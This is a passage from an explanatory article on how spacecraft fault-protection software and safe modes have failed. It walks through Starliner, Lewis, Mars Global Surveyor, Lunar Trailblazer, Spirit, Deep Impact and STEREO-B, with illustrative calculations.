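New Space Economy, a trade website, gives the fullest account of the detection logic in its summary of the report. The software monitored the pressure in each combustion chamber and stopped using a thruster if its pressure dropped too far, because unburnt propellant could collect in it and detonate. The low pressure was real, and there was a sound reason to stop using a weak thruster. The findings that SpaceQ reprints list no error in the detection logic among the probable causes. But the pressure in one chamber does not show whether the capsule can do without that thruster.

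The ground team recovered four of the five thrusters by commanding test firings one at a time. The fifth, B1A3, gave 11% of its normal thrust on one firing and none on the next, according to Inverse's *A Weird Final Test for Boeing's Starliner Uncovered the Likely Cause*. The team left it off for the rest of the mission. The investigators judged that backing away to try again later, or returning to Earth immediately, could have made the thrusters worse and put the astronauts at higher risk than testing the thrusters next to the space station.

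Similar detections had occurred on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Engineers blamed faulty sensors, according to New Space Economy, partly because they had so little data. The thrusters fired in pulses as short as 5 milliseconds, but the capsule recorded chamber pressure much less often than every 5 milliseconds. If it took ten readings a second (an invented rate), a 5-millisecond pulse would have a 5% chance of coinciding with one. The engineers mistook weak thrusters for broken sensors, the reverse of the error on Challenger, where the computer mistook broken sensors for an overheating engine.

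After docking, controllers test-fired 27 thrusters one at a time, as described in Boeing's *Starliner Docked Hot Fire Testing Complete* (2024). On the ground, engineers put a new thruster through a demanding sequence of more than 1,000 pulses. According to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024), one aim was to learn how returning the switched-off thrusters to service might affect the rest of the mission. The ground tests reproduced the bulging Teflon, but engineers couldn't tell from them how much use a thruster would tolerate before it weakened again.

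NASA therefore brought Starliner home without its crew in September 2024. For that flight, the team disabled the software that turns off malfunctioning thrusters. Two thrusters ran hotter than expected during the burn that brought the capsule out of orbit, but both kept working. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, did not immediately know whether the software would have turned them off. The successful return therefore does not prove that disabling the software was necessary.

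### How many removals can a vehicle bear?

The basic count is a subtraction:

removals the vehicle can bear = units working − units needed

| Vehicle and moment | Working | Needed | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, before the overflow | 2 inertial units | 1 for guidance | 1 |
| Challenger, before the first shutdown | 3 engines | 2 to reach orbit | 1 |
| Challenger, at about 7:00 | 2 engines | 1 to reach Europe | 1 |
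| Challenger, at 8:13 | 2 engines | 2 to reach orbit | 0 |

The first row is misleading because the same error would disable both inertial units. For any failure they shared, the rocket effectively had one unit and no backup.

The remaining equipment also has to be counted separately for each function. With five of these thrusters out of use, Starliner's service module still had 23 of its 28, but it could not move forward. On the return flight, one of the capsule's 12 thrusters, which steer it during descent, failed to fire. Eleven still worked, but only one of them could take over on the affected axis. The investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed any crew aboard.

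Take an invented spacecraft with 12 thrusters, four for each of three directions, that needs two working thrusters per direction. It can lose six if the losses spread out evenly, but only two if they all fall in one direction. If three thrusters fail at random, the chance that all three belong to the same direction is

3 × 4 ÷ 220 ≈ 5.5%

because 220 different sets of three are possible, and each direction accounts for four of them. A shared cause can make that unlucky set the likely one. Starliner's thrusters sit in housings called doghouses, where heat builds up, so neighbours tend to get hot together.

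Weak units reduce the margin further. Suppose all four thrusters for one direction have dropped to 60% of their normal thrust, and the software removes any thruster below 70%. Thrust is counted here in healthy thrusters, and the spacecraft still needs two:

| Thrusters removed | Thrust left | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | No |
| 2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | No |
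| 4 | 0 | No |

Every removal follows the rule, but even the first leaves too little thrust. Counting units would have allowed two removals. The software has to add up the thrust that would remain before it removes anything.

Switching off some thrusters can also make the rest fail sooner. If six thrusters share 60 firings a minute, each fires ten times. If fault protection switches off three, each remaining thruster fires 20 times and runs hotter. Heat and frequent firing were both part of Starliner's thruster problems, but it is unclear whether the early shutdowns hastened the later ones.

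One safeguard is to stop fault protection from switching off any unit the vehicle still needs. The software could instead mark the unit as suspect, use it as little as possible and test it when there is time. This rule needs exceptions because keeping a bad unit can also lose the vehicle. A thruster with unburnt propellant in it may detonate, and an overheating engine may explode. As with any alarm, the software has to weigh the risk of acting needlessly against the risk of not acting. But the harm from a needless shutdown grows with each unit already lost, so a threshold that suits the first of four thrusters will usually switch off the third too readily.

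It also matters whether a unit can be used again after protection takes it out of service. Starliner's software had only stopped using the thrusters, so controllers could test them and return the good ones to service. Ariane 5's inertial units could not be restored, because a unit that has stopped in flight can't readily determine its attitude again. There was also no time to try, since the rocket began to break up about two seconds after the second unit stopped.

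## What happens when safe mode is not safe?

When software cannot repair a fault, it usually puts the spacecraft in safe mode, in which it should need no urgent commands from the ground, according to NASA. The spacecraft enters safe mode by running a stored procedure, which works only if its designers' assumptions are true. Two NASA spacecraft ran out of power in safe mode because some of these assumptions were false. On the Lewis satellite, lost in August 1997, the assumptions had been wrong from the start. On Mars Global Surveyor, lost in November 2006 after ten years in space, a misdirected command had made one assumption false five months earlier.

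### A rotation that Lewis could not measure

The American company TRW built the Lewis satellite for NASA to test a faster and cheaper way to develop spacecraft. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) attributes the mission's failure to a flawed safe mode and to a team that relied on it without watching the satellite closely enough.

TRW's specification required safe mode to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help. Thrusters did the pointing, guided by a single gyroscope unit that measured rotation about the two axes that could turn the panels away from the Sun. The unit did not measure rotation about the third axis, the line from the satellite to the Sun. The designers thought this unnecessary, which seemed reasonable because a panel rotating about that line still faces the Sun.

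But no two thrusters push exactly equally, so each pointing correction can leave a small twist about the unmeasured axis. Suppose each correction adds 0.01 degrees per second, always in the same direction, and the satellite makes one correction a minute (invented figures). The unmeasured rotation is then:

- after 100 minutes: 1 degree per second
- after 4 hours: 2.4 degrees per second
- after 12 hours: 7.2 degrees per second

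TRW's only test of safe mode with real hardware lasted 100 minutes. In a simulation of about twice the required 72 hours, the spacecraft stayed stable, but the simulation assumed perfectly matched thrusters, no initial spin and the final orbit at 523 kilometres. Lewis was still at 300 kilometres, where there is more drag. Lewis's team had inherited the simulation from an earlier satellite project, TOMS. The TOMS engineers had studied unequal thrusters with a separate tool, but Lewis's team never did a similar study.

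After the loss, investigators added unequal thrusters to the simulation, and the simulated satellite spun up and lost control much as the real one had. Engineers on a commercial satellite with a very similar design had already found this instability and designed its safe mode to use more than one gyroscope unit. Lewis's designers had avoided that because they feared that a broken gyroscope would compromise safe mode, but their choice left the satellite unable to detect its own spin.

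### Why the spin changed axis

The spin might have been harmless about a different axis. An object's moment of inertia, which measures how hard the object is to set spinning, is generally largest about one axis, smallest about a second and intermediate about a third, all at right angles. A spin about either of the first two is stable, but a spin about the intermediate axis, which Lewis pointed at the Sun, is unstable. The same instability makes a tennis racket twist in the air when it is thrown end over end.

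Call the intermediate axis x, the smallest y and the largest z, with moments of inertia I and rotation rates ω. If the thrusters are off and the satellite is spinning mainly about x, small rotations about the other two axes change at these rates:

change in ω_y = (I_z − I_x) ÷ I_y × ω_x × ω_z

change in ω_z = (I_x − I_y) ÷ I_z × ω_x × ω_y

Both brackets are positive because I_x lies between I_y and I_z. Rotation about y therefore increases rotation about z, which increases rotation about y, so the wobble grows exponentially. If x had the largest or smallest moment of inertia, one bracket would be negative and the wobble would stay small.

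If the moments of inertia about the y, x and z axes are 1, 2 and 3 (invented values), the wobble grows roughly 38-fold with each full turn, whatever the spin rate. A wobble that starts at a ten-thousandth of the main spin reaches about a seventh of it after two turns.

The direction of a satellite's angular momentum stays fixed in space as bending parts and sloshing fuel use up its energy. The satellite settles into a spin about its axis of largest inertia, where a given angular momentum needs the least energy. On Lewis, that was the z axis, and the angular momentum pointed along the line to the Sun, so the z axis ended up on that line. The solar panels faced along the x axis, at right angles to z, so they were now nearly edge-on to the Sun. They stayed that way because the new spin was stable.

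### Two shutdowns and an empty control room

While they worked, the thrusters held back the wobble, but they had to fire more and more often. Lewis's software disabled the thrusters if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds about any axis within 61.4 seconds, or about 0.4% of the time. The designers set this limit to save fuel and to keep the thrusters from accidentally spinning up the satellite.

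In effect, the rule treated heavy firing as a fault in thruster control. The software disabled the first set of thrusters and switched to the backup processor, which used the second set. The spacecraft was still spinning, so the second set also fired too much, and the software disabled it too. As on Ariane 5, a single cause had disabled both the main unit and its backup.

To save money, TRW employed only one crew to operate Lewis, which NASA's managers learned only after the satellite was lost. By 25 August, the crew had seen three problems it could not explain. Lewis had switched to its backup processor around launch, and the data recorder that might have shown why would not play back. Then, after two orbits without contact, the satellite reappeared out of control, 28 degrees off the Sun and with 43% of its battery charge gone. The crew put it in safe mode, saw it hold steady for four hours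 and went to rest, leaving nobody to monitor it.

Lewis was unattended for about 12 hours. For the first seven, no ground station was available. Stations could have made contact after that, but the crew had still not returned when the flat spin began about four hours later. By the time they returned, the satellite was turning twice a minute and had used 72% of its charge. By the next contact, which lasted about five minutes, it had used 82%. The crew re-enabled the backup thrusters and commanded three one-second pulses against the spin. Only one fired because they had addressed two of the commands incorrectly, and they never regained contact.

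The board thought any of the earlier problems justified declaring an emergency, which would have brought in more people and more antenna time. According to NASA's *Monitoring of On-orbit Spacecraft Health and Performance During Early Mission Checkout* (1998), the team relaxed its monitoring because it wrongly believed safe mode was stable.

### The same weakness on a satellite that survived

TOMS-EP, a NASA ozone-mapping satellite also built by TRW, got into similar trouble in December 1998. The Lewis board states that TOMS-EP measured rotation about all three axes in safe mode. *The Recovery of TOMS-EP*, by Robertson, Sabelhaus and colleagues, instead describes a single two-axis gyroscope unit, like the one on Lewis. The paper is more detailed and draws on flight data, so it is probably right about TOMS-EP. If so, the dangerous change from the earlier design to Lewis's was the choice of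 axis.

TOMS-EP's designers knew about the missing measurement and compensated for it by pointing the axis of largest inertia at the Sun. Safe mode had worked six times. It first used thrusters to face the Sun, waited at least ten minutes for the reaction wheels to run down, and then put the satellite into a slow spin that needed hardly any fuel.

The seventh time, the wheels were still turning when the spin began, because friction in their bearings had fallen by more than 60% in less than two years. A similar wheel in a ground test had lost less than 25% of its friction in three years. The momentum left in the wheels made the satellite wobble, and the software never finished switching to the economical mode. The thrusters kept firing against a rotation they could not stop, and within about six hours they had used the last 11 kilograms of fuel.

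TOMS-EP was then spinning at 18 degrees per second, faster than Lewis, but its panels still faced the Sun. Engineers had about two weeks before the panels drifted too far from the Sun. They slowed the spacecraft with its magnetic torquers and returned it to operation by the new year.

This comparison suggests that Lewis's thruster cut-off was not the main flaw. Without it, the thrusters might have kept increasing the spin until the fuel ran out, as on TOMS-EP. The comparison also weakens the case that a night shift would have saved Lewis. Controllers contacted TOMS-EP four times during those six hours and could have disabled its thrusters each time. But the satellite was pointing correctly, and its telemetry did not include its growing rotation. A night crew on Lewis might have missed the same early signs, although it would have seen the battery draining hours sooner.

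### The correction that disabled Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor carried two control systems, and its operators tried to keep identical settings in both. One setting specified where the main antenna should point in contingency mode, the spacecraft's safe mode. In September 2005, operators updated it in the two systems at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the difference was too small to have any effect. In June 2006, after a memory readout revealed the difference, the team sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses.

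The misplaced data corrupted two settings, disabling the limits that kept the solar arrays from turning too far and changing the antenna's direction for contingency mode. For five months neither error had a visible effect, because no command drove an array past its limit and the spacecraft never needed the contingency setting. Hitomi's wrong thruster settings and a sign error in the software that pointed Lunar Trailblazer's solar array stayed hidden in the same way.

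On 2 November 2006, a routine command to turn the arrays away from the Sun drove one of them against its mechanical stop. Fault protection flagged the gimbal, the joint that turns the array, as stuck. It switched to a backup motor controller and then, as SpaceNews reported, to backup circuitry. The last telemetry anyone received came at the next contact, and it contained a series of alarms but also data showing that the array now moved freely.

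The spacecraft then turned to the attitude prescribed for a stuck array, which left one of its two batteries in direct sunlight. According to an early SpaceNews account, the battery's radiator, which should shed heat into space, was pointing at the Sun. The battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery early on every orbit. The other battery could not power the whole spacecraft alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. Controllers could not see any of this because the antenna was pointing away from Earth.

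Protective rules on the two spacecraft acted on a wrong diagnosis at four points:

| Spacecraft | Software detected | Diagnosis built into the rule | Real cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Heavy firing, first thrusters | Faulty thruster control | Unmeasured spin | Disabled them and changed processor |
| Lewis | Heavy firing, second thrusters | Faulty thruster control | The same spin | Disabled them too |
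| Mars Global Surveyor | Array not moving as commanded | Stuck gimbal | Array against its stop | Changed hardware and entered contingency mode |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Hot battery | Overcharged battery | Sunlight | Ended charging early |

The antenna error is not in the table because no rule diagnosed anything. The software simply used a stored number that was wrong.

The contingency attitude would have been unsafe even if the diagnosis had been correct. If the gimbal really had been stuck that day, the spacecraft would presumably have turned the same way and heated the same battery. However, a working antenna would have given controllers several hours to notice and turn the spacecraft back. A timer like Cassini's, which waits days before trying other radio equipment, would have been too slow.

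A single upload had both triggered contingency mode and cut the spacecraft's link to Earth, so the two errors had a common cause, unlike those on Hitomi.

This account is less certain than the one for Lewis's spin, because nobody received data from the hours in which the battery failed. The board calls the upload the "likely cause". It also mentions faint signals that a radio-science receiver recorded within hours of the alarms, which are consistent with the board's timeline. SpaceNews's early report describes another signal on 5 November, three days after the alarms, which is hard to reconcile with batteries that were empty by the 3rd. The board's preliminary report does not discuss that signal.

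### Which checks would have tested the assumptions?

The Lewis board's formal recommendations concern management, such as independent technical reviews and clear responsibilities. Its technical appendix adds that a review of the safe-mode tests by other engineers would probably have exposed the flaws. The Mars Global Surveyor board's proposals were more specific. NASA announced two of them: reviewing unusual changes to stored data more thoroughly before upload, and evaluating contingency modes for overheating. NASA said the board's final list had ten key recommendations. Some of the checks below come from the preliminary report and the announcement, and the others are inferences from the accident.

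| Assumption | Possible check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stored settings are right | Review unusual changes before upload, and all settings periodically | Board |
| Stored settings are right | Read the memory back after every change and simulate safe mode with those values | Inference |
| The safe attitude is cool enough | Analyse each contingency attitude before it is needed | Board |
| The safe attitude is cool enough | Turn the spacecraft if a part heats up after it enters safe mode | Inference |
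| A hot battery is full | Compare the charge put in with the charge taken out | Inference |

According to Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure*, the board's chair, Dolly Perkins, told reporters that nothing obvious between June and November would have led anyone to the error, and that operators did not have to double-check the upload or test its effect. Another memory readout in June would probably have revealed the error, since an earlier one had revealed a difference too small to matter. It would have had to cover the whole memory, because a check of only the intended address would have shown that the correction was missing there, but not what it had overwritten elsewhere.

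Newer spacecraft reduce this risk by accepting higher-level commands and finding the memory location themselves, according to Fuk Li, who ran JPL's Mars programme. That prevents data from being written to the wrong address, but it would not have helped Hitomi, because the values its operators loaded were themselves incorrect.

A thermal analysis on the ground has to cover every attitude that fault protection may choose, including ones like the "somewhat unusual" orientation that the board noted Mars Global Surveyor had entered. An onboard temperature check would cover cases nobody had analysed, but it helps only if the spacecraft has a better attitude to turn to. A broken sensor could also make the check turn the spacecraft out of a good attitude.

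The charging check is the simplest, because a battery that has given out more charge than it has received since it was last full cannot be overcharged. Suppose each battery holds 12 units, the spacecraft draws 10 units during the dark part of each orbit, half from each battery if possible, and sunlight can return up to 6 units to each. If the hot battery gets no charge at all, the two run down like this (the numbers are invented to fit the board's estimate of five to six orbits):

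| Orbit | Hot battery before darkness | Other battery before darkness | Enough for 10 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | Just |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | No |

By the second orbit, software that kept this count would show that the hot battery was five units short of full, so overcharging could not explain the heat. Stopping the charging might still be right, since charging can damage a hot battery. But the software should also look for another source of heat while both batteries still held most of their charge.

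### How much a good record proves

SpaceNews reported that Mars Global Surveyor had entered contingency mode four times in six months earlier in its mission, and that controllers restored contact each time. Those recoveries happened before the team corrupted an antenna setting in June 2006, so they were no evidence that safe mode would work with the corrupted setting. Whenever someone changes a value that safe mode uses, earlier recoveries stop being evidence that the next one will succeed.

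It takes many successful entries to show that even an unchanged safe mode is reliable. TOMS-EP's safe mode had worked six times, but that can't rule out a serious flaw, because a safe mode with a 39% chance of failing on each entry would still work six times in a row about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The wheel bearings were also tighter during those six entries than they were by December 1998. TOMS-EP's engineers had tested for the worst cases they could think of, and Robertson and colleagues recommend also testing conditions that are better than expected, such as unusually low friction.

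JPL now requires a spacecraft to stay safe for at least twice the longest planned gap between contacts. Lewis had a seven-hour gap, so this rule would have required 14 hours, and its specification already called for 72. A longer requirement would have made no difference, because the simulation left out the thruster imbalance and passed at 144 hours.

Software can also check some assumptions at the moment it relies on them. On NASA's EPOXI spacecraft, safe mode became unstable because it assigned work to a reaction wheel that was switched off. NASA's *Autonomous Transfer to Reaction Wheel Control May Lead to Safing Instability* (2009) concludes that checking each wheel's status would have added little complexity. On TOMS-EP, the best protection would have been to measure the wheels' speed and wait for them to stop, but safe mode had turned off the electronics that measured it, in case those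 electronics had caused the fault.

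## What happens when restarts and automatic responses collide?

Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA probe designed to map water on the Moon, lost contact with Earth the day after its launch on 26 February 2025. A sign error had turned its solar arrays away from the Sun. Controllers corrected the arrays, but false alarms and other faults kept restarting the spacecraft, and each restart turned the arrays away again.

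*Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (Melito, 2025) presents the findings of NASA's review board, which interviewed more than 50 people at NASA, JPL, Caltech and the spacecraft's builder, Lockheed Martin. NASA did not publish the report (Moon Monday, *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure*). It became public in 2026 through a Freedom of Information request, according to NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026), which puts the cost of the mission at $72 million and the pointing error at 180 degrees.

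The board concluded that the team could have recovered from any one of the faults with enough time, but not from all of them together.

### Four alarms without an over-voltage

A monitor in the power system looked for over-voltage, meaning a voltage high enough to damage equipment. Its threshold was too low, so it tripped four times although the voltage was never too high. Melito gives the main events in this order:

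1. The monitor tripped for the first time.
2. The power supply apparently reset and cut power to the radio. The signal disappeared for about 12 minutes, and the main computer restarted.
3. Controllers discovered that safe mode was pointing the arrays away from the Sun.
4. The monitor tripped again. Its response collided with safe mode, and the computer restarted a second time.
5. The monitor tripped a third and a fourth time.
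6. The power supply apparently reset again and switched off the radio, but this time the main computer kept running.
7. The radio came back with the wrong configuration. By the time it worked properly, the battery was almost empty.

The power supply resets are partly inferred from gaps in the signal and the last faults in the computer's log. The board blames them on another piece of fault protection, which could reset the whole power system when the main computer and the power supply failed to communicate, as they sometimes did.

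Four of the six root causes the board accepted were in fault protection: the wrong threshold, the collision between responses, the response that reset the power system, and a limit on restarts. The other two were the sign error in the safe mode commands and the misconfigured radio.

### Two responses commanding the same arrays

When the over-voltage monitor tripped, its response was supposed to stop the safe-mode sequence (a stored list of commands) and then run its own. But it used an abort command that didn't work with the flight software. The safe-mode sequence kept running, both sequences sent commands to the solar arrays, and the conflict restarted the computer.

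Melito traces this to a design that let two parallel authorities put the spacecraft into safe mode. Melito doesn't name them in the slides, but Trailblazer's fault protection combined a commercial software package with sequences that Lockheed Martin wrote, so these are probably the two. Lockheed Martin had not examined what would happen if several sequences ran at once.

Testing for this is laborious. Suppose a spacecraft has ten responses of 20 commands each (invented figures). Testing each response alone takes ten runs. If any response can interrupt any other after any command, the number of cases is

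10 × 9 × 20 = 1,800

With a single authority, every monitor sends its request to one piece of software, which decides what runs. If that software always lets one response finish before starting the next, only the order of the two matters, and 10 × 9 = 90 cases remain.

The drawback of a single authority is delay, because a second fault may be too urgent to wait for the first response to finish. The authority therefore needs priorities and a reliable way to stop a response partway through. Trailblazer's over-voltage response had no reliable way to stop another response. A single authority would still have needed a working abort command, but engineers would have had only one to test, instead of one in every response that might interrupt another.

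### Why the repair did not last

After the team turned the arrays towards the Sun, the corrected setting existed only in the computer's temporary memory. The team had not changed the copy in permanent memory that the computer loads when it starts, so every restart brought back the wrong setting. The low threshold also remained in place and caused further restarts.

A temporary repair can be enough if restarts are rare. If the arrays deliver no power until someone corrects them, their average output is

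average power = full power × (1 − repair time ÷ time between restarts)

Take a spacecraft that uses 100 watts and has arrays that deliver 250 watts in full sunlight (again invented figures):

| Time between restarts | Time to repair | Average power | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 hours | 208 watts | Charges |
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 167 watts | Charges |
| 3 hours | 2 hours | 83 watts | Drains |

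In the last row, the team repairs the arrays successfully every time and still loses the spacecraft.

Trailblazer's team was also slow to diagnose the faults. The mission had no formal anomaly response team, nobody was clearly in charge, and some people worked for more than 24 hours without a break. The Caltech and JPL operators did not know the flight software well enough to handle the problems themselves. Melito adds that if a power specialist had looked at the battery data before the loss of signal, they would have noticed something seriously wrong.

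### Four hours of signal without control

The last reset of the power supply opened all its switches, including the radio's. The main computer did not restart with it, so the communications software still had its old record of the radio's state, which was now wrong.

For about four hours, controllers could detect Trailblazer's carrier, the radio wave that normally carries its data. They expected they could send commands, and had prepared to turn the arrays to the Sun and upload files that corrected both safe mode and the over-voltage limits. These repairs were right, but the misconfigured radio could neither accept commands nor send telemetry.

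The radio was configured correctly the third time it came on after a reset, but within five minutes the battery was too low to power it.

Earlier, when the computer and the power supply both restarted, contact returned after about 12 minutes. This comparison suggests that restarting only one of two connected units can be worse than restarting both, since the other unit keeps outdated information. After any interruption, the software could read the radio's actual state instead of relying on its own record.

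The board also lists the restart limit as a root cause and calls it a "dead-end". A limit stops a spacecraft from restarting forever, but engineers still have to decide what the spacecraft should do once it reaches the limit. NASA blacked out parts of the released slides, and the rest do not show what Trailblazer did at that point. NEAR's limit on computer swaps had a similar flaw, because reaching it let the momentum dumps run for longer.

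Controllers and volunteers listened for Trailblazer for months in case sunlight reached its panels again. The recovery attempt ended on 6 July 2025 (Ehlmann, Bellerose and colleagues, 2026, *Lunar Trailblazer Spacecraft Tracking and Mission Recovery Attempt*). The spacecraft now orbits the Sun and will come back near Earth after 14 years.

### The missed test and the lost correction

Trailblazer's sign error arose because the commands measured each array's rotation about an axis pointing out of the spacecraft, while the hardware used an axis pointing inwards. A command to turn an array by θ therefore turned it by −θ, leaving it off by 2θ. An array that should have turned by 10 degrees would be 20 degrees off and lose only 6% of its power. One that should have turned by 90 degrees would face directly away from the Sun.

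A test running from the final software to the moving array should have caught this. The test was mandatory, but engineers never ran it with the final flight software and commands. They tested the motors, which moved as the hardware document specified. Someone noted that the two arrays turned in opposite directions, but the team closed the issue, reasoning that the software commands allowed for it. Shortly before shipping the spacecraft, engineers loaded a new safe-mode configuration and ran a shortened test, but by then the arrays could not move.

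Engineers had calculated the arrays' launch positions with the same wrong axes, so a cross-check against those positions would not have revealed the mistake. Janus, a related pair of spacecraft that NASA had cancelled, had the same mistake.

A power specialist had found the right value for the threshold and written it down before launch, but the correction never reached the final fault protection documents or the software. The project held a last review of its flight settings, but Melito describes it as more of an education session for the operators than a check of the values.

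Corrections can also disappear after they have reached the software. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) describes a ground test in which a clock fault left a NASA spacecraft unresponsive. Engineers fixed the software and repeated the test successfully. Later versions exposed the flaw again, but nobody noticed at first because this test was not among the ten that the team repeated for each new version. Another group happened to find the flaw while checking a simulator.

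Lockheed Martin's engineers had also seen the communication errors and power supply resets on the ground. They couldn't fully explain them and had no time to replace the power supply, so they relied on fault protection to handle them in flight. The board criticises them for trying to control a recurring problem without knowing its root cause. This approach added responses to a system whose responses already interfered with one another.

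### Spirit: the restart that recreated the fault

On 21 January 2004, NASA's Mars rover Spirit began restarting its computer, and was soon doing so continuously. Unlike Trailblazer's over-voltage alarms, Spirit's alarms were correct. Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* explains how correct alarms led to a restart loop.

Spirit stored its data in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. A commercial software library kept a table in working memory that listed all the files. When operators deleted a file, the library freed the space in flash but kept the entry in the table, so the table could only grow. A wrong setting let the table take all the free memory. When the rover next tried to create a file, another wrong setting made the system suspend the task instead of reporting an error. A health monitor detected the suspended task and restarted the computer.

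Each restart cleared Spirit's working memory, but the software then read the flash memory and rebuilt the table, which filled the working memory again. Spirit alternated between copies of its software at each restart, but this didn't help because every copy read the same flash memory.

Other automatic functions made matters worse:

- The suspended task still had exclusive control of the file system. The routine that shut the rover down for the night waited for its turn indefinitely, so Spirit stayed on and drained its batteries.
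- A restart erased the position of the main antenna. When the rover next tried to use that antenna, a different fault response concluded that there was a radio problem and lowered the command rate to 7.8125 bits per second. For a while, the engineers couldn't explain why the rover answered only at that rate.

The designers had expected that a start-up error might repeat, so the software waited 15 minutes before the first restart, 15 before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the cycle. This allowed about 48 restarts a day but gave controllers time to send commands. They received their first complete transmission from the rover because it fell by chance within one of the hour-long pauses.

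Controllers broke the loop with a command that electronics on the rover carried out without the flight software. The command set a bit that made the software, at its next start, ignore the flash and create a small, empty file system in working memory. Controllers sent it repeatedly for more than two and a half hours. Spirit then started normally and, that afternoon, finally shut down on command.

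This repair was temporary too, because the bit reset whenever the power went off. Controllers had to send the command again each Martian morning when they wanted this mode. Unlike Trailblazer's controllers, they could keep up, because the rover woke at a predictable time after sunrise and did not restart by itself once in this mode. Within two weeks of the first restart, the controllers had deleted old files, erased the flash and returned Spirit to normal operation.

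In April 2004 the team installed new software with a permanent version of the bit. The software also made the rover enter the reduced mode by itself after several restarts and kept its shutdown routine from waiting forever. The engineers left out the most direct repair, a fixed limit on the size of the table, because nobody knew how the rest of the software would behave when the table reached that limit, and testing this properly would have delayed the other improvements. Instead, operators monitored the free memory and stopped work if it fell to 800 kilobytes.

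Reeves and Neilson write that without the reduced mode, NASA might well have lost the mission. The idea for the mode came from Mars Pathfinder, an earlier lander, and the mode's designers had not foreseen this fault.

### Deep Impact: the date that never passed

Deep Impact, a NASA comet probe, last communicated with Earth on 8 August 2013. A month later, JPL's *Team Attempts to Restore Communications* (2013) reported that the probe's computers were probably restarting continuously. Michael A'Hearn, the mission's chief scientist, said that the fault protection software would have misread any date after 11 August 2013 (Vergano, 2013, *NASA Declares End to Deep Impact Comet Mission*). He also called the problem an overflow in the onboard time (Clark, 2013, *NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission*).

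A'Hearn did not give the format of the clock in either interview, but the date fits a simple explanation. A 32-bit counter can hold 2³² values. If it counts tenths of a second from the start of 2000, it runs out after

2³² ÷ 10 ≈ 429,500,000 seconds ≈ 4,971 days

which is 11 August 2013. If this is right, engineers could have calculated the date before launch. The original mission lasted only six months, though, and NASA kept extending it. As on Ariane 5, a number outgrew its format once the vehicle was operating outside the conditions its software was written for.

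A restart could not help because the clock would still show a date after 11 August. To break the loop, controllers would have needed to change the clock, change the software, or disable the check that triggered the restarts. They sent commands for weeks without success.

Deep Impact also had much less time than Spirit. A rover that stops working stays where it is and gets sunlight again the next day, but a spacecraft whose computer keeps restarting can't control its thrusters, so its orientation drifts. According to JPL, controllers no longer knew where Deep Impact's antennas were pointing, and its power supply was in doubt because the solar array was fixed to the body.

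This account is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody received any data from the restarts. JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013) says the exact cause is unknown and mentions only a potential problem with the computer's time tags.

### STEREO-B: a restart that removed a working sensor

STEREO-B and its twin STEREO-A observed the Sun from opposite sides. Like Cassini, each carried a timer that responded to a long gap in commands from Earth. The STEREO timer restarted the whole spacecraft after three days without a command, according to a NASA statement reprinted in *Loss of Contact with STEREO Behind* (Cowing, 2014).

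In early 2015, STEREO-B was due to pass behind the Sun, which would block commands for about 60 days. The timer that restarts the spacecraft when it goes too long without a command would therefore restart it about 20 times, even though restarting could not restore contact while the Sun blocked the signal. NASA (2015) acknowledges that engineers had not designed the spacecraft for this, and lists among its lessons the need for a way to disable or change such a timer.

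The team decided to rehearse the restart while it could still communicate with the spacecraft. The rehearsal on STEREO-A went well in July 2014. On 1 October 2014, STEREO-B's timer ran out as planned and the spacecraft restarted. Its signal came back very weak and faded within minutes.

Just before the restart, STEREO-B had been healthy. Its star tracker was working, and its gyroscopes were off because their lasers wore out with use. NASA reconstructs what probably followed:

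1. The restart switched the star tracker off and on, and the tracker could not find its attitude in time.
2. Fault protection switched on the inertial unit as a substitute.
3. Within seconds one of its gyroscopes failed and began to report a rotation that did not exist.
4. The software sped up the reaction wheels to counter the rotation. When they reached their limit, it fired the thrusters, which set the spacecraft spinning. A time limit stopped them after seven minutes.
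5. The spin settled about the axis of largest inertia, as on Lewis. The solar panels were then edge-on to the Sun, and within hours the battery was empty.

A gyroscope had failed in much the same way before, and fault protection had stopped using the gyroscopes within about a minute. The spacecraft recovered quickly and without harm because the star tracker was still providing a good attitude estimate. This time, the restart made the star tracker unavailable.

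Only three packets of data survive from after the restart. They show that the inertial unit was on and that a gyroscope had failed. The rest of the account comes from analysis and simulations, but later evidence supports it. When controllers briefly regained contact in August and September 2016, the spacecraft was rotating about the predicted axis, according to NASA's *STEREO MOC Status Report* (2018). They could not stop the rotation before they lost the signal again. Their revised plan for another attempt used fault protection as little as possible.

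The rehearsal probably only made the loss happen sooner. Without the rehearsal, the timer would have restarted STEREO-B behind the Sun with the same worn gyroscopes, and nobody could have seen what happened.

Even a restart that nearly always works becomes risky through repetition. STEREO-A was behind the Sun for 105 days, which means about 35 restarts. If each had a 1% chance of losing the spacecraft (an invented figure), the total risk would have been

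1 − 0.99³⁵ ≈ 30%

STEREO-A came through safely. By then its team had added a rule for a simultaneous failure of the star tracker and the inertial unit.

### When does a restart help?

A restart clears working memory and returns equipment to a known starting state. It helps when the fault is in either of these, such as when a cosmic ray has changed a value in working memory. It can't remove a cause in permanent memory, in worn hardware or outside the spacecraft.

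| Spacecraft | Cause of the trouble | Effect of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR | Thrusters left in control of pointing | Restored control by the wheels |
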